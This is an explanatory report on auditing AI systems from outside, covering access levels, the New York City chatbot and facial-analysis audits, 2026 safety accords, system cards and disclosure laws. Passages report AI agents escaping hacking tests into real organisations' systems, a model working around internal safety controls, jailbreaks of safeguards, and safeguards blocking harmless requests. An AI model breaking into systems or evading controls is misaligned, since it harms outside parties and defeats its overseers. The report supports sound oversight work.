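# Auditing black-box AI systems from outside: capability disclosure, third-party audits and procurement requirements

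## What is a black-box audit, and who are the outsiders who carry one out?

A black-box audit is a structured check of an AI system by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The auditor compares the outputs with a stated claim or standard, such as a vendor's promise of accuracy or a law against discrimination, and reports a finding. The name comes from software testing, where engineers treat a program as a sealed box when they cannot or choose not to read its code. Most people who rely on AI systems, and many of the governments that buy them, cannot read the code.

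Suppose a city agency buys a chatbot that answers questions about local rules from a reseller. The reseller rents a language model (the large program that composes the answers) from a developer over the internet. It adds written instructions, a store of city documents and a filter for unwanted questions, and sells the result as one product. Nobody at the agency can see the model, because the developer keeps it on its own computers, and the reseller may keep its instructions secret too. Staff who want to know whether the answers are right have to ask the chatbot questions and check its replies.

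In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot of roughly this kind, on Microsoft's cloud platform, to tell business owners about city regulations. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) pointed out that there was little public information about it. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked it questions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists answers that allowed employers to take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops to refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), but kept the bot online. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, and the next administration took the bot down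 in February 2026.

The reporters needed no cooperation from the city or Microsoft. But they could not tell from the answers whether the errors came from the model, the documents it drew on or the instructions it was given.

### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort an auditor's access into four kinds. Applied to the agency's chatbot, they look like this:

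| Access | What the outsider gets | With the agency's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Type questions, read answers |
| Grey-box | The same, plus a partial view of the workings | Also see how probable the model rated each word, or read its reasoning text |
| White-box | The model's weights, architecture and internal activations | Trace what happens inside the model, or train it further to see what emerges |
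| Outside-the-box | Documents and people | Read the reseller's instructions and test results, interview its engineers |

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. Activations are the numbers the model computes while producing a particular answer.

The boundaries between these kinds of access are not firm. Casper and colleagues put training data in the outside-the-box group, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, counts it as part of white-box access. If an audit report mentions only "white-box access", readers can't tell whether the auditor saw the training data. Grey-box access is even vaguer. In its least restrictive form, it lets an auditor run any process on the model except copying it.

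Access to documents and staff is also separate from access to the model. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, organisation charts, approval emails, user complaints and staff interviews among the things a company could open to an auditor. An auditor could study all of these without querying the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also as the minimum for any audit. Documents describe a system, whereas outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box testing also works whatever the internal design, and queries are easy to repeat. But the paper overstates the case when it calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. They hold only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the provider serves the auditor the same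 system as everyone else. Casper and colleagues stress that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and will miss failures elsewhere.

### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, written for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, that people in the field often use these words interchangeably, along with "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). The vocabulary was still unsettled in August 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments in a draft on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

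Brundage and colleagues offer the most usable set of definitions. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. If the agency asks its chatbot 200 questions about tenancy law and counts the right answers, it is evaluating. *Verification* checks whether a specific claim is true. If the reseller advertised 95 per cent accuracy, testing that figure is verification. (Engineers use the word more narrowly, for checking whether a system works as specified, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does the same.) An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. *Assurance* is the justified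 confidence that an audit produces, and it comes in grades.

Whether the New York reporters carried out an audit depends on which definition one uses. Brundage and colleagues advocate what they call frontier AI auditing, which requires deep access to non-public information, and the reporters had none. *Auditing large language models* (2023) records a narrower and older sense of the word, in which an auditor probes a system with different inputs and assesses the outputs. It also distinguishes adversarial audits, in which independent actors without privileged access try to expose harms, from collaborative ones, in which the company takes part and the aim is assurance. The reporters' work fits the adversarial kind well, and the phrase "black-box audit" only makes sense in the narrower sense of "audit".

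Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define assurance differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They borrow from accounting, where they say an audit checks a firm's records against the activities behind them, and assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. In their version for AI, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is punitive in spirit. Assurance examines both process and outcomes throughout the system's life and is meant to be constructive. They therefore treat an audit as one part of assurance, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat assurance as the product of an audit. Because the term has both meanings, a buyer who writes "independent assurance" into a contract could reasonably expect either a signed opinion or a long series of staff interviews.

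Kim and colleagues admit that other researchers use "audit" for what they call assurance. Their point about timing is hard to defend, because *Auditing large language models* describes audits both before and after release. The contrast between outcomes and processes is more useful, because a black-box test can observe only outcomes.

Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, draws another distinction in a post on the forum LessWrong, between assessors who generate facts and those who analyse evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR also analyses evidence, as when it reviews a risk report written by the developer Anthropic. Buck finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* group the two together, since they seem to need different skills. Black-box testing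 generates facts, but someone still has to work out what those facts imply about risk, and that person may need documents that the tester never sees.

### The model, the system and the company

The *model* is the trained program on its own. The *deployed system* is the model plus everything around it in use: hidden instructions, filters on what goes in and comes out, tools such as web search, and routing software that decides which model or computer handles a request. The *company* is the organisation that builds or runs all this, including its security, staff and decision-making.

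A black-box test examines the deployed system, but only as a whole. Casper and colleagues point out that a tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest. For example, after bad press about New York's chatbot, the city appeared to limit the kinds of questions the bot would answer. A tester who then met a refusal could not tell whether it came from the model itself, an instruction given to the model, or a filter that blocked the question before the model received it.

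A model's score can depend heavily on the company that hosts it. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) used *IB²*, a test protocol from the company Iterate.ai, to send the same 128 office tasks to two hosting companies that served identical model weights. The model scored 26.12 on one host and 62.25 on the other. The lower-scoring host rejected any request with more than four images, although the test called for as many as thirteen. The higher-scoring host cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (word fragments), although it advertised a maximum of 262,144. Each host ran the tasks only once, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the hosts set these limits, and nobody could learn them from the model's name. Outsiders can't control all of these settings for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that a score for the model alone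 is not available in such cases.

How much this matters depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole system, because a result for the bare model would not represent what people use. It also concedes that once a system can search the web, a test of its memory becomes a test of its searching. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) asks evaluators to state which object their claim is about and to list the tools, prompts and permissions involved. The agency is buying the whole product, so it is right to test the whole product. It would be mistaken only if it then concluded that "the model" is safe or unsafe and applied that verdict to another product that uses the same model.

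A black-box test cannot examine the company behind the system. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reported that an audit by the New York state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how its government should use AI. Auditors could not have found this by questioning a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk from a whole system and organisation by only one part, such as a single component tested in isolation. For example, passing a black-box test does not show whether a thief could steal the model.

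### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). An outsider sees only performance. Repeated success is good evidence of a capability, but failure is ambiguous because the system may lack the skill, the tester may have asked badly, or a filter may have interfered with the result.

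*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be fully able to find the most productive allocation and still assign responsibilities unfairly because it favours one gender or age group. A test of its skill on cases where gender and age play no part would miss the problem.

They also show why the two need different mathematics. The usual model of capability gives the chance of success on a task as

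P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability is always better. With a propensity there can be too little or too much, so the formula needs a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The factor A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely while the propensity θ lies between the limits and becomes less likely as θ moves beyond either one. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capability.

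The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tools for measuring propensities are still rough. Romero and colleagues used one AI model to write test questions for 28 propensities and another to rate which range of a seven-level scale each question called for. The second model matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions, and came within one level at both ends of the range on 83.2%.

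### Who the outsiders are

**Buyers** want to know whether the product will do their job and whether they will be held responsible for its mistakes. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, note that companies without much AI expertise may use AI as a black box, and cite the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements. A buyer is an outsider to the model, but not a third party in the strict sense, because it is a party to the sale. Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include another department of the same firm.

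**Regulators** want to know whether a company is obeying the law, and may be able to demand more than black-box access. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models through requests for information, access to models and recalls.

**Government institutes** test what new AI systems can do, above all whether they have dangerous capabilities, and generally do not impose penalties. For one of its testing programmes, NIST (2025) defines the object of study as a generative AI system that it can reach through an API, the connection programs use to exchange requests and replies. The UK's institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes have found safety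 problems that developers then fixed.

**Hired evaluators** answer the question their client sets. *Auditing large language models* mentions technology companies that commission reviews from firms such as PwC and Deloitte to manage their own risks. Hired evaluators may get documents and interviews that other outsiders don't, but who pays them also affects how far others can trust the result.

**Academics** look for findings that apply to more than one product, such as how bias arises, how people get round safeguards and what private data models leak. Casper and colleagues note that most of this research has historically used models whose parameters, data and methods were public. With closed commercial systems, academics often have only the same access as any customer.

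**Journalists** want to know whether people are being harmed, and they can question a public chatbot without anyone's permission. One plainly illegal answer from a city's official chatbot is enough for a story, but an agency deciding whether to renew the contract needs to know how often such answers occur, which requires counting them across a proper sample of questions.

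## Why do governments and buyers want deployed AI systems measured from outside?

A company that sells an AI system knows how it built the system and how the system performed in tests. The buyer knows only what the company reports, and the company earns more if the report is favourable. Some of the people a faulty system harms, such as tenants who get wrong advice from a city's chatbot, take no part in the sale, so buyer and seller can both be satisfied while others are harmed. Advocates of audits conclude that someone other than the seller should measure the system. Each part of this argument is open to objection, and the conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support.

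### Do sellers really know more?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how a buyer's ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose half of all chatbots are worth $100,000 to a city agency and half are worth $40,000, and the agency can't tell them apart. It will pay no more than the average, $70,000. If a good chatbot costs $80,000 to build, its maker stops selling it and only the bad ones remain. The maker of a good chatbot could afford to spend up to $20,000 proving its quality, provided the agency believed the proof.

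In January 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that consumers, businesses and governments had to trust what the leading AI developers said about their own safety tests. Nobody required the developers to run those tests or to report them to a particular standard, and few outsiders could repeat the harder ones. Hatheway (2026) wrote in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. Limited access to computing power and expertise matters a great deal when testing whether a new model could help to build a weapon, but much less when asking a chatbot 200 questions about tenancy law.

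However, sellers don't always know more than buyers. The maker of a general-purpose model may never have tested it on New York's housing rules, and the city's lawyers know the right answers better than the maker does. Without such tests, the maker has no results to hide, but someone still needs to measure the system, and the buyer may be best placed to do it.

### Do reputation, competition and liability already keep sellers honest?

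Outsiders who read a company's disclosure can't tell what the company left out, even when it reports bad news about itself. In 2026, for example, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

Competition can push sellers to reveal how good their AI systems are, but only if outsiders can measure those systems, or at least credibly threaten to. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that the seller of the best product has a reason to reveal its quality. Buyers then suspect every seller who stays silent, so the seller of the second-best product reveals its quality too, and so on until only the worst are silent. This argument depends on buyers being able to check what sellers reveal. If any seller can claim 95% accuracy and nobody can test the claim, a good seller gains nothing by being truthful.

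Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects market pressure to make AI sellers hire auditors. He told Kahn that large corporate customers may demand audits before they buy, insurers may require them before they write a policy, and investors may want them before they invest billions.

Liability works more slowly than outside measurement and can miss faults. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that landlords may refuse housing vouchers, the tenant may never discover the error and so never sue. Some faults are also invisible in any single case. If a system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, no woman can tell from her own rejection, so someone has to compare the rejection rates. When a claim does succeed, the buyer may have to pay, as Air Canada did for its chatbot's false statements. Buyers therefore have their own reason to want the system measured before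 they deploy it.

None of this proves that someone other than the seller must do the measuring. Hatheway draws a comparison with medicines, which drug companies have to test in clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. The seller runs those trials and the regulator examines the results, so the comparison supports outside checking more than outside testing. The difference hardly matters for a deployed chatbot, since an outsider can question it as easily as the seller can, but it matters a lot for tests that need a great deal of computing power or secret information.

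### The facial-analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known demonstration of what outsiders can achieve. It tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in another, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by gender and skin type. They had only black-box access, so they sent the photographs through the companies' ordinary interfaces and counted the errors in each group.

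The three products looked respectable overall, with between 88% and 94% of guesses correct. None of them erred more than 0.8% of the time on lighter-skinned men, but two were wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

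| Company | All faces, error in 2017 | Darker-skinned women, error in 2017 | Darker-skinned women, error in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions, which improved most on the group they had served worst. The two companies it had not named had error rates in 2018 close to those it had found for the others a year earlier. This strongly suggests that publicity led to improvements that ordinary competition had not.

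The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, though. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. A company that knows which photographs an auditor uses can also tune its product to similar ones without improving it much on other photographs. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested how well its product guessed gender, while its police customers used it for a different task, matching faces. The objection was fair about the scope of the test, but it did not account for the errors the researchers found.

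IBM's case also shows why it matters who measures a system. IBM tested its new version on a similar set of politicians' photographs that it had gathered itself, and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. The two tests used different photographs and may have used different settings, so IBM may have reported its result accurately. But a customer who had read only IBM's figure would have expected a much lower error rate than the outsiders found.

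The companies later did more than fix error rates. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender-guessing feature. The audits gave critics numbers to cite, but they don't deserve sole credit for decisions made during a national political crisis.

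### How the matter became urgent in 2026

In 2026 concern spread from unfair AI products to uncontrolled ones. Developers were testing how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) could hack, and some agents got out of the tests and into real organisations' systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that one hack by OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website. These incidents clearly harmed people who were neither buying nor selling the systems. No customer could have discovered them by questioning a finished product,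 because they happened during the developers' own tests.

The heads of leading AI companies committed to evaluation by independent auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

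On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). More governments joined later, bringing the total to nearly 30 countries, according to a Finnish foreign ministry figure reported by Jefferson Public Radio. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, and the statement is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The signatories would have to pass laws to make the testing and evaluation mandatory.

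Eight days later, on 29 September, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord was a change of course for the administration, whose officials had distrusted the politics of many safety evaluators. Eastland recalls that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

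The accord has four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The outsider is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. That is narrower than measuring whether a model is safe, because a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended. Trump called the document "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observed that the signatories set no penalties and did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards the auditors would apply.

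A third text followed on 9 November, when governments and companies meeting in Paris signed a call for AI safety and security. Developers agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This could help buyers more than the White House accord does, because they could compare models. Six countries and ten companies signed, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta, which had signed in Washington, had not signed in Paris. The Paris text is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre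 at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but told Global News, for *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The White House accord had no deadlines until December. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 (quoted in CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the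 December deadline by signing a contract.

### What developers want outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, set out its members' view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes three possible jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's own tests, by repeating them or by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or they can supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, for instance in classified subjects. Only the first two jobs help a buyer who doubts the seller's claims, because an outside biologist who designs a test for a developer does not vouch for the developer's conclusions by doing so.

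The Forum insists that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Its main argument is sound, since a developer's staff know the system and its history far better than a visitor can. Repeating a full set of tests is also expensive, the same model can give different answers to the same question, and some methods would expose trade secrets or dangerous information. Few advocates of audits would disagree, since they want outsiders to check the developer's work, not take it over. The main dispute is over who decides when and how thoroughly a system is assessed. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths they judge most useful. This lets developers keep much of the advantage over buyers that outside checks are meant to remove.

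Outside measurement can also be unreliable even when everyone agrees to it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an evaluators' industry group, still considers such results among the best evidence available.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two of the state's bills on AI auditors, fears companies will have their models tested to reassure the public rather than to find problems. She told Jefferson Public Radio she has heard from evaluators that they have to be careful if they want a company to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

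Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this kind of performance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology is less sure, because organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge how thorough the work was.

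## What do developers disclose about their models' capabilities?

A developer's main disclosure about a new model is its system card, which it publishes at release to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, has more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with help from outside testers, so the card is largely the company's own account of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, its ability to improve AI, and OpenAI's internal use of it.

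### What goes into a capability claim

One claim in Anthropic's card is that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. That number means little without several other details.

The test has 66 tasks, many of them in science and engineering, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran the final saved copy of Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, its own programming tool. It set "thinking effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, to the maximum. Choices like these are part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best possible performance. The model made 15 attempts at each task, or 990 in all. The standard error (roughly, how far a measured score typically falls from the true one) was between 1.6 and 2 percentage points.

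Fable's safeguards probably also lowered its score by a few points. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, scored 60.9% on the same tasks, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Anyone can use Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos directly.

Anthropic's standard error for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is probably too small for anyone who wants to know how the model would do on other tasks. It matches the textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of successes and n the number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) comes to about 1.6 points. This formula treats all the tasks as equally hard. On a related test of 70 scientific tasks, it would give Fable 5.1 a standard error of 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. A given model solved two-thirds of those tasks either at least 80% of the time or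 at most 20%, so its score depends heavily on which tasks the test includes. The card therefore seems to report different kinds of uncertainty for the two tests.

Anthropic also withholds a good deal. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The September card describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and material generated by other models.

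Even basic details can be wrong when a disclosure is first published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Two days later, the company corrected several figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable" and changed the effort setting it had given for one result. It listed the corrections in a change log.

Researchers have proposed standards for reporting capability tests. Under *EvalCards* (2025), a developer would name each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and give the score, the metric and how it prompted the model. It would also list the languages it tested, because a claim that a model supports many languages doesn't show that anyone tested them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They complain that developers may describe a score as "above human average"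 without saying which humans they mean, and sometimes give no human comparison.

Anthropic gives a human baseline for a virology test, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. But a change in Anthropic's test software reversed the order of two other models on the same test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old software, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 after an update. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and a reader who saw only one set of scores should not treat them as meaningful either.

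### Which statements can an outsider check?

An outsider with an ordinary account could check some of the claims in the September card by querying Fable 5.1, but not those that matter most for public safety.

| Statement in the card | Can an outsider check it by querying the public model? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Yes, by paying to run the same tasks with the same tool and settings |
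| Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on it | No, because the public cannot query Mythos |
| Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% on CursorBench | Not independently, because the coding company Cursor drew the tasks from its own use and customer traffic, and ran them in its own product |
| Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch | Only in part, because an outsider can count blocks now but can't return to the launch |
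| Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity | An outsider could disprove this by finding one, but could not confirm it |
| Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks | No, because the public version blocks risky biology |
| Inside Anthropic, the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | No, because this requires Anthropic's internal records |
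| The model has not led to a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of AI progress | No, for the same reason |

Outsiders have already checked Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores for older models. Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 52.3% and Fable 5 at 42.0%, and the test's public leaderboard lists them at 51.8% and 44.5%. This agreement is good evidence that Anthropic reports its coding scores honestly, but much weaker evidence about its biology results, which came from different methods and relied partly on an earlier snapshot without safeguards.

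Some statements also become harder to check over time. DRACO, a test of research reports, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to grade the answers. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the choice of grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, so its results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

### What the law requires

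No US federal law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, to disclose their models' capabilities. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required such disclosure since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet them.

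| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with most duties on those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers above the same thresholds, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
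| To the public | A safety framework, and a report by the time each new model is deployed | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| To an authority | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 15 days | Similar summaries, and critical incidents within 72 hours | A model report by the time the model goes on the market, and reports of serious incidents |
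| What they may redact | Material that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial and safety details in the public version, but nothing in the authority's version unless national security law requires it |

In California, large developers must publicly report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can include this information in a system card. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries, and developers must warn an authority of imminent danger to life within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban would not normally cover an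 inflated coding score.

New York's law originally differed more from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the March 2026 version closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The biggest remaining difference may be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The department could therefore ask for more detail later without a new law.

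The EU code requires more detail about the tests themselves. Signatories have to explain how they elicited a model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether the model misunderstood the task or the grader marked a good answer wrong. A company that can't finish its report in time can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. A separate chapter of the code covers technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build products on a model, such as the reseller of a city's chatbot. Purchasing rules and contracts mostly determine which documents developers owe directly to public buyers.

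None of these duties makes a developer publish everything a buyer might want. California requires developers to disclose more to the public than the EU does, while under EU rules more of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. A city agency in New York would get most of its information from the public system card.

### How full are the disclosures?

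*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score was 40.69. IBM came first with 95, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models.

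The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. Because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, the fall does not show that the same companies became 17 points less open. Some companies' scores rose, including that of AI21 Labs, which went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release. The code may not have caused the difference, since more open companies may also be more willing to sign. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the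 researchers on updates scored considerably higher, so a high score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

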